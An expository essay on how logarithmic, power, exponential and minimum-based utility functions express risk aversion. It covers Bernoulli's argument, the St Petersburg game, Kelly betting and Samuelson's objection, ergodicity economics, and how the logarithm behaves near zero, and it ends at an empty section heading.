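# Logarithmic and minimum-based utilities as expressions of risk aversion

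## How the shape of a utility function expresses an attitude to risk

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an agent picks the option with the highest average utility. The agent may be a person, a government choosing policies for a whole population, or a machine with a programmed objective. The function's shape determines how much risk of a bad outcome the agent will accept for a chance at a good one, so anyone who specifies a utility function also specifies an attitude to risk, whether or not they intend to.

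People who want a utility function to express caution about risk often use the logarithm or the minimum. The logarithm falls without limit as its argument nears zero. The minimum counts only the worst case, the worst-off person or the least satisfied objective, depending on what is being compared. We can compare these two functions with each other and with milder alternatives by using a gamble that gives an even chance of ending up with a total of 4 or 100, for an average of 52.

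### Expected utility and its arbitrary scale

The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show how utilities come from preferences. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4, and these numbers represent the same preferences as the first set.

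Preferences thus fix u only up to scale and shift, because multiplying u by a positive constant or adding any constant changes no choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to temperature, where converting Celsius to Fahrenheit takes a multiplication and an addition. The sign of a utility therefore has no meaning. The value of ln x is negative whenever x is below 1, but such an outcome need not be bad.

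John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent's preferences over lotteries can be represented by the expected value of a utility function exactly when they meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). A component that two lotteries share doesn't affect the choice between them (independence). Finally, for any bad, middling and good outcome, some lottery between the bad and the good is exactly as attractive as the middling one (continuity), a condition that extreme caution tends to violate.

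### Concavity and the certainty equivalent

A function is concave when each further unit of x adds no more utility than the one before. Under the logarithm, moving from 52 up to 100 raises utility by 0.65, while moving from 52 down to 4 lowers it by 2.56. An agent with this function therefore prefers a sure 52 to an even chance of 100 or 4. Preferring the average outcome of a gamble to the gamble itself is called risk aversion.

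Jensen's inequality gives the general result that, for a concave function u, the average of u(x) never exceeds u at the average of x. Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, proves it by expanding u around the mean. The first-order term averages to zero, and the second-order term contains u'', which is nowhere positive. Conversely, if an agent never prefers a gamble to its average, the curve of u never dips below a straight line between two of its points, so u must be concave.

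The certainty equivalent measures the agent's attitude to risk. It is the sure amount that the agent values as much as the gamble. The gap between the gamble's average payoff and its certainty equivalent is the risk premium, which the HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* describes as the most income an agent would give up to avoid the risk. For the logarithm, the expected utility is ½ ln 4 + ½ ln 100 = ln 20, so the certainty equivalent is 20. The same steps give the other rows below, where γ and α set the strength of two families of curves derived in the next part.

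| Rule | u(x) | Certainty equivalent of 4 or 100 | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | x | 52 | 0 |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | 1 − e^(−0.01x) | 40.9 | 11.1 |
| Logarithm | ln x | 20 | 32 |
| CRRA, γ = 2 | −1/x | 7.7 | 44.3 |
| Minimum | none | 4 | 48 |

The minimum has no entry under u(x) because it is a rule for whole gambles, and no utility curve produces it. If the chance of 4 falls from a half to one in a million, the minimum is still 4, but if the chance falls to zero, the value jumps to 100. No mixture of 4 and 100 is therefore exactly as good as a sure 20, which violates continuity.

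### Measuring the curvature

The second derivative of u cannot measure risk aversion by itself because, as Crawford explains, multiplying u by ten also multiplies u'' by ten but leaves the agent's choices the same. Dividing by u' cancels the factor of ten. Kimball notes that economists had associated risk aversion with concavity since Bernoulli in 1738, but recognised −u''/u' as a good measure of it only in the 1960s, with the work of Pratt and Arrow. Pratt's *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1964) tied the measure to the insurance premium an agent would pay, and also considered risks as a proportion of total assets.

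Toda (2017), in *Risk Aversion*, gives a short derivation. An agent holds x and faces a small gamble with mean zero and variance σ². Let a be the amount that the agent would pay to avoid it. Expanding both sides of the indifference condition gives

u(x) + ½u''(x)σ² ≈ u(x) − u'(x)a, and so a ≈ (−u''/u') · σ²/2.

The premium is half the variance multiplied by −u''/u', the coefficient of absolute risk aversion. When the gamble multiplies the agent's holdings x instead of adding to them, and the premium is the fraction of x the agent would give up, the same steps give −x·u''/u', the coefficient of relative risk aversion.

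These results apply to small gambles, and an even chance of 4 or 100, with a variance of 2,304, is not small. For logarithmic utility, the formula evaluated at the mean of 52 predicts a risk premium of about 22, but the true premium is 32.

Holding each coefficient constant gives the two standard families of utility function. If −u''/u' equals a constant α, integrating once shows that ln u' falls linearly in x, so u' is proportional to e^(−αx). Integrating again, with a convenient scale and shift, gives the constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) utility u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx). If instead −x·u''/u' equals a constant γ, then u' is proportional to x^(−γ), which gives the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ). At γ = 1 the formula divides by zero, but u' is then proportional to 1/x, whose integral is ln x, so the utility is logarithmic. As γ grows without limit, the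 certainty equivalent approaches the gamble's minimum payoff.

The families respond differently when the gamble changes. Adding 100 to both outcomes raises the CARA agent's certainty equivalent by exactly 100, to 140.9. It raises the logarithmic agent's from 20 to 144.2, because a gap of 96 between the outcomes matters less to someone who has more. Multiplying both original outcomes by ten raises the logarithmic certainty equivalent tenfold, to 200, but raises the CARA one only to 109.3.

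Some pairs of utility functions therefore cannot be ranked by risk aversion. By the Arrow–Pratt theorem, as Crawford states it, one agent's certainty equivalent is at or below another's for every gamble exactly when its −u''/u' is at least as high at every x. For the logarithm, −u''/u' is 1/x, which is higher than CARA's 0.01 when x is below 100 and lower when x is above 100. The gamble of 4 or 100 lies entirely in the range where the logarithm is more risk-averse. For an even chance of 400 or 10,000, the order reverses, and the certainty equivalent is 2,000 under the logarithm but 469 under CARA.

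Toda thinks that most people have a γ between 2 and 5, and cites Mehra and Prescott's suggestion of 10 as an upper bound. His test is a coin toss that either cuts lifetime income by 10% or raises it. For the toss to be acceptable, the raise must be at least 11.1% under logarithmic utility, 12.5% at γ = 2 and 20.4% at γ = 5. Above a γ of about 7.6, no raise is large enough, so 10 seems high for an upper bound.

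### Other kinds of caution

Expected utility theory can represent risk aversion only through the shape of the utility function, but people can be cautious for reasons that have little to do with that shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but dislikes giving up a guaranteed minimum. Expected utility theory has to assign both the same kind of concave function, although only the drinker with the low tolerance values the second cup less.

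Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility separates the two motives. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by a function r of its probability. With u(x) = x and r(p) = p², an even chance of 4 or 100 is worth 4 + ¼ · 96 = 28. This is less than the expected value of 52, so the agent is cautious even though u is linear.

Caution about small sums is also hard to explain by curvature. The economist Rabin recounts an example from Hansson in which a CARA agent is indifferent between a sure $7 and an even chance of $0 or $21. That agent must prefer the $7 to any lottery with less than about a 38% chance of a gain, however large the prize, because CARA utility has a ceiling. If $0 has utility 0 and the ceiling is 1, the indifference gives $7 a utility of 0.382, so a lottery with less than a 38.2% chance of a gain always has a lower expected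 utility. Rabin's own theorem extends the point to every concave function. An agent who rejects an even bet of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth must also reject an even bet of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all. This result does not apply to a logarithmic agent, but only because such an agent does not meet the premise, since it accepts the $100 bet once its wealth exceeds $1,100.

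Loss aversion is a more natural account of such refusals. A loss-averse agent compares outcomes with a reference point, usually the status quo, and weighs shortfalls more heavily than gains. In the simplest version, u is a straight line with a kink at the reference point. If the reference point is 50 and each unit below it counts double, the gamble of 4 or 100 has a certainty equivalent of 39.5. If the reference point moves below 4 or above 100, the certainty equivalent returns to 52, because the gamble no longer straddles the kink. With the reference point at 50, the agent would pay 0.25 to avoid a coin toss between 49 and 51, while the logarithmic agent would pay 0.01. Loss aversion is one of several candidates. O'Donoghue and Somerville (2018), in *Modeling Risk Aversion in Economics*, stress that a number of models outside expected utility capture the basic intuition of risk aversion,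 but that none is perfect.

The same mathematics can express aversion to inequality, with people in place of possible outcomes. Suppose that half a population has 4 and the other half has 100. Averaging the logarithms again gives ln 20, so this distribution is as good as one in which everyone has 20. Gajdos and Weymark (2012), in *Introduction to inequality and risk*, trace the close connection between research on inequality and research on risk to two 1970 articles, one by Atkinson and the other by Rothschild and Stiglitz. But a reason to use the formula for risk is not necessarily a reason to use it for inequality. A risk-averse person accepts a lower average for their own protection, whereas an inequality-averse planner takes from some people for the sake of others. The planner also needs a common scale for comparing different people's gains and losses, and individual preferences don't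 provide one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people with identical preferences over every lottery may still differ in how much is at stake for them.

A hard constraint such as "never risk ending below 10" rules out the gamble of 4 or 100, and would do so however large the upside. "Never risk ending below 3" permits the gamble and doesn't otherwise affect its value. Such constraints allow no trade-offs, so they conflict with continuity. Many people say they would accept no chance of death in exchange for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. This is a good argument against constraints that forbid any probability of disaster, but a weaker one against constraints that cap the probability at some low level.

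### Ruin and harm

A cautious agent may want to avoid ruin or harm. Ruin is an outcome after which no later gain is possible, often set at x = 0. Harm is an outcome below a stated reference level, from which recovery may be possible. If ruin is at 0 and the reference level is 50, an outcome of 4 is harm but not ruin.

An agent with the kinked utility function above is averse to harm but has no special aversion to ruin. The function is a straight line below 50, so an agent that has fallen to 10 is indifferent between staying there and risking its survival on a fair coin toss for 0 or 20.

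The reverse is also possible. Let u(x) = x for every positive x, and let u(0) = −1,000. This agent values an even chance of 4 or 100 at its mean, 52, and would give up nothing to avoid the risk. But it would exchange a sure 10 for an even chance of 0 or some prize only if the prize were above 1,020. The function is still concave, since a drop at the lower end of its domain doesn't violate concavity. Yet −u''/u' is zero at every positive x, so the Arrow–Pratt coefficients don't reflect the agent's aversion to ending up with 0.

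The logarithm combines both aversions in a single curve, so a designer who uses it cannot adjust one without changing the other. No static utility function captures the fact that ruin is permanent, so a designer who scores one round at a time has to explicitly include in u(0) the gains that ruin would forfeit.

### What the designer chooses

Risk aversion is always aversion with respect to some quantity. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities on what attitudes to risk developers should give to AI systems that act with little supervision, uses a definition of this form. The choice of quantity can matter more than the choice of curve. If x is the proceeds of one gamble, an agent with logarithmic utility values an even chance of 4 or 100 at 20. If x is total wealth and the agent has another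 1,000 elsewhere, the same function values the gamble at 50.9, close to the risk-neutral value of 52.

The choice of zero point has a similar effect. Suppose a designer decides that 3.9 is the level of ruin and measures x from there. The outcomes become 0.1 and 96.1, and the certainty equivalent, converted back to the original scale, falls from 20 to 7.0. This shift would not change a CARA agent's choices.

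Changing units, by contrast, doesn't affect the choices that logarithmic utility implies, because measuring in cents instead of dollars only adds a constant. Under CARA, a designer who switches to cents but forgets to divide α by 100 gets a certainty equivalent of 469 cents, or $4.69, instead of $40.90. It makes sense to argue about the curve and its parameter only after settling these matters.

The designer also has to decide what to combine before applying the curve. Suppose a coin toss gives one of two people 4 and the other 100. The total is 104 whichever way the coin lands, so applying the curve to the total ignores the risk each person faces. Applying it to each person's expected amount, which is 52 for both, ignores the inequality that will result. Averaging the logarithms of their final amounts gives a result equivalent to 20 each. *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*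 addresses the same difficulty with the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, by proposing a family of measures broad enough to count inequality both before and after the uncertainty resolves. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, instead finds the equally distributed equivalent in each possible state and takes the expectation of those. If the amounts stand for well-being and the logarithm measures inequality, his method gives 20 when the coin decides who gets the 100, and 52 when it decides whether both people get 100 or both get 4.

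## Logarithmic utility and the arguments for it

A designer who has decided what x measures still needs a reason to choose the logarithm over other concave curves. Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 argument concerns what wealth is worth to the person who has it, while John Kelly's 1956 argument concerns how fast wealth grows when a gambler bets repeatedly. Both lead to the logarithm, but each has disputable premises.

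### Bernoulli's premise

In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, the English translation of his Latin paper, Bernoulli (1954) imagined a poor man with a lottery ticket equally likely to pay nothing or 20,000 ducats. He thought the man would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000 ducats, 1,000 less than its average payoff, but a rich man would be foolish to refuse to buy it at that price. He concluded that people should judge a gamble by the average utility of its outcomes.

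This conclusion does not yet say which utility function to use. The logarithm comes from a further premise, that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. If b is a constant, then

du = b · dx/x, and so u(x) = b ln x + constant.

Bernoulli defended the premise by comparing two people who live on the income from their fortunes, one of 100,000 ducats and the other of 100,000 half-ducats. He argued that a ducat means as much to the first person as a half-ducat means to the second, so a gain of one ducat gives the second person twice as much utility. The argument assumes that someone with half the fortune lives the same life at half the scale. Bernoulli allowed for exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who needs another 2,000 ducats to buy his freedom and so values them more than a poorer man would. He thought such cases exceedingly rare, but rent, debts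 and medical bills create similar thresholds for many people.

Bernoulli's definition of wealth includes more than money. A beggar who collects 10 ducats a year would not accept 50 ducats to never beg or earn again. If the least he would accept is 100 ducats, Bernoulli counted the beggar's wealth as 100 ducats. Only someone who is starving has no wealth in this sense, so the definition keeps almost everyone away from zero, where the logarithm falls without limit. A designer who sets x equal to a bank balance loses this protection, because a bank balance can be zero.

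Bernoulli also used the logarithm to explain insurance. A merchant in St Petersburg expects a cargo worth 10,000 rubles from Amsterdam. Five ships in a hundred sink on this route, so the average loss is 500 rubles, but the cheapest insurance costs 800. The merchant should still buy it if his other wealth is below 5,043 rubles, and an insurer should sell it only if he has at least 14,243. Both can gain from the trade because the insurer's greater wealth makes him less averse to a risk of this size. Other CRRA utilities also explain the trade, with different thresholds, so the example supports declining absolute risk aversion more than the logarithm.

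### The St Petersburg game

Bernoulli's best-known application of logarithmic utility is to a game that his cousin Nicolaus devised. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if this happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. The first heads comes on toss n with probability 1/2^n and pays 2^(n−1) ducats, so every possible toss adds half a ducat to the average payoff, which is therefore infinite. Yet Nicolaus thought that any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell his chance for 20 ducats.

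The logarithm makes the value finite. If Paul has no other wealth, his expected utility is

(0/2 + 1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + …) · ln 2 = ln 2,

so his certainty equivalent is 2 ducats. Bernoulli calculated that the game is worth about 3 ducats to someone who already has 10, about 4 to someone with 100 and about 6 to someone with 1,000.

The St. Petersburg game is a good argument against valuing gambles at their average payoff, but not for the logarithm in particular. Bernoulli's paper reproduces a letter of 1728 in which the mathematician Gabriel Cramer solved it with a square root. With u(x) = √x, the average utility of the prizes is about 1.71, the same as the utility of a sure 2.9 ducats. Cramer also suggested treating all prizes above 2^24 ducats as equally good, which gives the game a value of 13 ducats even if utility is linear below that level.

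In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger objected that larger prizes bring the paradox back. Suppose a player with wealth w ends up with w · e^(2^n) if the first heads comes on toss n. The logarithm of the player's wealth then rises by 2^n with probability 1/2^n. Each possible toss adds 1 to the expected gain in utility, so the sum is infinite. The same construction works against any utility function without an upper limit, because someone can always choose prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on in units of utility. Menger concluded that utility must be bounded.

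Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, replied that Menger had left out the price of the ticket. For a player with $100, the smallest prize in Menger's game is $639, so a player who pays $100 for a ticket cannot lose. Menger was therefore wrong to think it obvious that no normal person would stake a whole fortune. At a price of about $739, heads on the first toss leaves the player with nothing, and Peters argues that the unlimited loss of utility then outweighs the unlimited expected gain. An agent with logarithmic utility therefore stops buying at a finite price, whereas a risk-neutral agent would pay any finite price even in the original game.

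This reply does not remove the difficulty. At $738 the agent still buys, although it has an even chance of ending up with 91 cents. Peters concedes that real people would be unwise to follow the rule literally in this game, because the rule assumes that they can play such games repeatedly. The difficulty also arises in versions where the ticket price plays no role. For example, an agent with logarithmic utility would exchange $1 million for one cent and a one-in-a-million chance of playing Menger's game for free, because a millionth of an infinite utility is still infinite.

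A limit on prizes is a better answer. If nobody can end up with more than $10^15, the one-in-a-million chance adds at most 0.00004 to expected utility, while falling from $1 million to one cent lowers utility by 18.4, so the agent refuses. Such a limit is reasonable for money, since heads on the fifth toss would already bring a player with $100 to about $8 quadrillion. It is harder to justify when x measures something with no known maximum. A CRRA agent with γ above 1 needs no limit on prizes because its utility is bounded above. For example, −1/x never rises above zero.

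### Scale invariance

Bernoulli's comparison of ducats and half-ducats suggests a more general argument. Suppose that multiplying every outcome by the same positive number k never changes which gamble an agent prefers. Then u(kx) and u(x) can differ only in scale and shift, so there must be numbers a(k) and b(k) for which

u(kx) = a(k) · u(x) + b(k).

Differentiating with respect to x gives k · u'(kx) = a(k) · u'(x), so the ratio u'(kx)/u'(x) depends only on k. Among continuous functions, only powers have this property, so u' is proportional to x^(−γ) for some γ. The utilities with such derivatives make up the whole CRRA family, including the square root at γ = ½ and −1/x at γ = 2.

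Logarithmic utility requires the stronger assumption that a(k) = 1, which means that doubling wealth adds the same amount of utility at every level. Bernoulli's half-ducat argument tacitly assumes this. One can agree with him that a rich and a poor investor should split their portfolios in the same proportions and still think that the poor investor gains more from doubling their money. At γ = 2, going from 100 to 200 adds ten times as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

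All members of the family are scale-invariant, but they differ in how large a gain an agent needs to accept an even chance of gaining or losing half its wealth. At γ = 1, the agent is indifferent if the gain would double its wealth. At γ = ½, a 67% rise is enough. At γ = 2, no gain is large enough.

### Kelly's argument from growth

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, reached the logarithm without any assumption about what money is worth. He considered a gambler who receives tips over an imperfect communication line and reinvests all winnings. Suppose that the tips let the gambler win an even-money bet 60% of the time, and that the gambler stakes a fixed share f of current wealth in each round. After N rounds with W wins and L losses, the initial wealth V₀ has become

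V = V₀ · (1 + f)^W · (1 − f)^L.

Taking logarithms and dividing by N gives the growth rate per round. By the law of large numbers, the share of wins approaches 0.6, so the growth rate approaches

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

This is also the expected logarithm of the factor by which wealth changes in one round. Setting its derivative to zero gives 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), so f = 0.2. The gambler should stake 20% of wealth each time, which gives a growth rate of about 2% a round.

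| Share staked | Growth of average wealth per round | Long-run growth rate per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | ruin, almost surely |

Staking everything maximises average wealth, which grows by 20% a round, but a few gamblers end up with all the money. After 20 rounds, fewer than 4 in 100,000 still have any, and each of them has more than a million times their initial wealth. Kelly remarked that the average would be little comfort to a gambler who is probably broke. At the other extreme, *The Kelly Criterion* considers someone who starts with $100 and stakes $1 on each of 300 tosses of the same coin. This player expects to make $60 and is unlikely to go bust. A player who instead stakes 20% of current wealth on each toss and wins the expected 180 ends with about $42,000.

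Kelly proved that, in an endless game, a gambler who stakes the best share of his money on each bet will almost surely get ahead of anyone who stakes another fixed share, and stay ahead. He attributed this to the fact that logarithms of wealth add up from one bet to the next, so the law of large numbers applies to them. He insisted that it had nothing to do with the value the gambler attaches to money. If the gambler could bet only one dollar a week and could not reinvest his winnings, the payoffs themselves would add up, so he should maximise their average.

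### Samuelson's objection

Kelly pointed out that, if the game stops after a known number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler compares being broke with having a fortune. Paul Samuelson (2011) built his objection on this point in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, which dates from 1971. He accepted that the growth-maximising investor is almost certain to end a long sequence with more wealth, but denied that this makes the strategy optimal for someone with a different utility function. For every CRRA utility function except the logarithmic one, the strategy is suboptimal however long the sequence lasts, and it never becomes a good approximation to the best strategy.

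The 60% bet shows how large the disagreement can be. An agent with γ = 2 and u(x) = −1/x tries to minimize the average of 1/x. Kelly's strategy of staking 20% multiplies this average by 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1 in each round. The agent is therefore indifferent between Kelly's strategy and not betting at all, even over 300 rounds in which $100 typically becomes $42,000. It prefers to stake 10.1% in each round, and considers 300 rounds of this, starting with $100, as good as having about $2,100 for certain.

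Rare runs of bad luck explain the result. Only about 3 in 10,000 gamblers who stake 20% win 150 rounds or fewer out of 300, and they end up with 22 cents or less. Yet these runs account for more than half of the average of 1/x. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) proves a general version. Over a long horizon, the expected utility of a CRRA agent depends almost entirely on what happens at one particular frequency of good and bad rounds, and the agent behaves like a Kelly bettor who plans for that frequency. At γ = 2 the best stake is 10.1%, which Kelly's formula recommends for a coin that wins 55% of the time, so the agent bets as if it were unluckier than it expects to be. At γ = ½ the best stake is 38.5%, the Kelly stake for a coin that wins 69% of the time.

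Eden and her co-authors endorse neither side, but their theorem supports a defence of logarithmic utility that does not depend on an infinite game. Within the CRRA family, only the logarithmic agent plans for the frequency it will almost certainly see. Anyone who thinks it unreasonable to let vanishingly unlikely histories decide a long-term plan therefore has a reason to choose γ = 1, though greater concern for the people in the worst of those histories is a reason to choose a higher value.

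Defenders of Kelly betting usually accept Samuelson's mathematics. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, agrees that maximising expected log wealth is optimal only for logarithmic utility, and says that no proponent had claimed otherwise. He also agrees that a Kelly bettor can do badly over a very long sequence of bets. In a simulation he cites, 1,000 gamblers each start with $1,000 and follow Kelly's rule for 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14% on the amount staked. The median gambler ends with $17,269 and 166 end with more than $100,000, but 130 fail to make a profit and the worst result is $18.

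In practice, he suggests betting less. A "half Kelly" bettor stakes half the recommended amount and keeps the rest in cash. In the same simulation, the median falls to $8,043, but only 46 gamblers fail to make a profit and the lowest result is $145. Half Kelly approximates the best strategy for γ = 2, which stakes 10.1% in the example above, compared with 20% for full Kelly. A defender who recommends half Kelly for safety therefore accepts that the choice of γ depends on how much safety the investor wants.

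Kelly's remaining claim is about which portfolio ends up ahead. Ziemba quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who considered it fair to say that a portfolio does better in the long run if it eventually overtakes another and stays ahead forever. Markowitz added that an investor who has a finite life and needs to spend money may have no reason to choose such a portfolio. It can also take many rounds before the lead becomes very likely. In the 60% game, someone who stakes 20% has about a 70% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes 10% after 100 rounds, and that chance takes roughly 1,050 rounds to reach 95%.

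Kelly's rule can also look reckless. With a 90% chance of winning an even-money bet, it recommends staking 80% of all wealth. A logarithmic agent never risks losing everything, but it will risk very large losses if the odds are good enough.

### Ergodicity economics

Samuelson treated the choice of utility function as a matter of taste. In ergodicity economics, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters, taste plays little part in that choice. Peters (2019) claims in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* that careful attention to ergodicity resolves many puzzles in economic theory. A quantity is ergodic if its average over many parallel copies of a process equals its average over time in a single copy.

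Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, show why the distinction matters with a repeated bet on a fair coin. Heads multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, but one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical player who keeps going loses almost everything. After 50 heads and 50 tails, $1 has become about half a cent, although the average over all sequences of 100 tosses is more than $131. Since each player experiences only one sequence, Peters and Gell-Mann argue that a rational agent should maximise the growth of its wealth over time.

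They don't need a utility function for this, but they must know how gains accumulate. If each gamble multiplies wealth, the change in ln x is ergodic, and maximising its average also maximises long-run growth. If each gamble adds an amount that doesn't depend on the agent's wealth, the change in x itself is ergodic, and the agent should be risk-neutral. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) matches other utility functions to processes in the same way. Cramer's square root, for instance, corresponds to a process in which fluctuations increase with wealth, but less strongly than in the multiplicative case.

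On this account, the logarithm is right only where gains compound. By the same reasoning, an agent would be risk-neutral if it earned a fixed fee for each task and could not invest the proceeds, like Kelly's gambler with his weekly dollar. Peters and Gell-Mann think most real wealth is closer to the multiplicative case, since a millionaire is more likely than a penniless person to gain $10,000. They admit that their methods offer little insight into one-off gambles, although they consider such gambles unrealistic.

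Economists have objected to both the diagnosis and the remedy. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, point out that expected utility theory makes no assumption about processes over time. It ranks probability distributions, including those of one-off choices, and does not require anyone to receive the average it calculates. Peters's complaint that people cannot collect the winnings of their copies in parallel universes therefore does not apply to the theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions do not involve repetition either.

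Doctor and colleagues also give a counterexample to growth maximisation. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, which is certain to leave less than a cent. In each round, process B multiplies wealth by 10 with a probability of 99.99%, and otherwise by 10^(−200,000). Process B turns the $10,000 into $10 million with a probability above 99.9%, and almost everyone would choose it. But its average growth rate is lower than process A's. Process A changes the base-10 logarithm of wealth by −3 in each round, while the tiny chance of disaster alone contributes −20 to the expected change under process B.

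An ergodicity economist can answer that three rounds are too few for a time average to matter. Over 100,000 rounds, process B almost certainly leads to disaster. Peters had already written in his reply to Menger that time averages matter in practice only if a system has enough time to explore the relevant possibilities. This answer defends the theory by restricting it to long sequences. It doesn't help an agent with logarithmic utility, which has to prefer process A even over three rounds, because the expected logarithm is the same quantity under either interpretation.

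The programme predicts that people become more risk-averse when gains compound. Meder and colleagues tested this in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019). Participants started each of two treatments with about $150 and made 312 choices between pairs of fifty-fifty gambles. The gambles added or subtracted money in one treatment and multiplied the participant's total in the other. At the end of each treatment, the experimenters carried out 10 of the choices, picked at random. Participants were more risk-averse in the multiplicative treatment, and their estimated risk aversion was close to the value that maximises growth.

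Doctor and colleagues dispute this interpretation. The experimenters analysed each choice as if participants received its outcome immediately, but they paid participants only at the end and kept that payment between $0 and about $560. Multiplicative gambles are also harder to evaluate. People tend to underestimate exponential growth, and they become more cautious when they are unsure of the probabilities or find a calculation difficult. This could explain why risk aversion increased, but it would not by itself explain why the estimates were near the growth-maximising value. A test that made both treatments equally easy to evaluate would better distinguish the two explanations.

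*‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience* (2023), a later critique, goes further. It interprets the programme as a recommendation to maximise the geometric growth rate of an investment, an idea much older than the programme, and says the programme lacks testable implications. The complaint about testability seems too strong, since the experiment could have contradicted the programme. But the point about the idea's age is fair. When ergodicity economists recommend the logarithm to an agent with compounding gains, they rely on the same mathematics as Kelly, and Samuelson's question of why the agent should want to maximise growth also applies to them.

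### Estimates of γ

If the choice of γ is a matter of taste, evidence about people's tastes can at least narrow the range. The experiment by Meder and colleagues suggests a value near 1 when gains compound, though there are doubts about its design. According to Ziemba, Samuelson's letters seemed to imply that −1/x, for which γ = 2, explains the data better than the logarithm does. Toda puts γ between 2 and 5 for most people.

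No single degree of risk aversion is likely to fit everyone. Peters suggested that people may differ less than their circumstances do, but Doctor and colleagues cite a study of 2,939 people in 30 countries as one of thousands that found differences between individuals. Eden and colleagues say it is still an open empirical question whether CRRA utility adequately describes people's attitudes to risk. If it doesn't, an estimate from laboratory bets of a few hundred dollars may be a poor guide to decisions that involve a person's whole wealth.

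They also distinguish this question from the normative question of which attitude policymakers should adopt. People's behaviour may reflect mistakes, such as underestimating exponential growth, that a designer has no reason to copy.

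## The logarithm at zero and the idea of infinitely bad ruin

The estimates of γ discussed so far come mostly from choices that leave people well above zero. A designer may instead prefer the logarithm because ln x falls to minus infinity as x approaches zero. Ruin at exactly x = 0 is then infinitely bad, so no risk of it is acceptable, but this gives much less protection than one might expect.

### How slowly the logarithm falls

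Both the depth of ln x and its slope, 1/x, grow without limit as x nears zero, but the depth grows far more slowly.

| x | ln x | Slope, 1/x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 100 |
| 10^(−6) | −13.8 | 10^6 |
| 10^(−100) | −230 | 10^100 |

Because the logarithm falls so slowly, rare disasters that stop short of zero lower expected utility only slightly. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of ending up with 4 and otherwise gets 100.

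| Utility | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 99.9999 |
| Logarithm | 99.9997 |
| CRRA, γ = 2 | 99.998 |
| CRRA, γ = 5 | 92.1 |
| CRRA, γ = 10 | 18.6 |

The logarithmic agent would pay about 0.0003 to remove the risk, a little over three times the average loss. The agent with γ = 10 would pay more than 81 because its utility is proportional to −1/x^9. Falling from 100 to 4 multiplies 1/x^9 by nearly 4 trillion, which easily outweighs the one-in-a-million probability.

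Lowering the bad outcome from 4 to 0.01 reduces the logarithmic certainty equivalent only to 99.999. The bad outcome would have to be about 10^(−4,363) to bring the certainty equivalent down to 99, but at exactly zero the certainty equivalent is 0. The infinite aversion to ruin therefore applies only at x = 0, and a designer whose x can become tiny but never reaches zero gets none of it.

### Options that the logarithm cannot rank

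When x can be exactly zero, a logarithmic agent prefers any sure positive amount to any gamble with a chance of ruin. It would take a sure 0.01 over a gamble with a 99.9999999% chance of paying 100 billion and otherwise nothing. The agent is certain to avoid ruin only if it has a completely safe option.

If every option carries some risk of ruin, every option has an expected utility of minus infinity. A 1% chance of ruin, a 50% chance and certain ruin all get the same score, so an agent that breaks ties at random might pick any of them. Almost every real action has some tiny chance of ending in disaster, so the function gives no guidance to a designer who takes that chance seriously.

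The von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity condition fails here. A gamble between 0 and 100 is worth 100 if it has no chance of ruin and less than 10 if it has any, so no probability of ruin makes it exactly as good as a sure 10.

Treating all these scores as ties also violates independence. The agent prefers 100 to 10. But if a coin toss decides whether it gets its prize or is ruined, its expected utility is minus infinity for either prize, so it becomes indifferent between them. Declaring the two gambles incomparable does not help, because the preference for 100 still disappears and completeness fails too.

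### Ranking ruin separately

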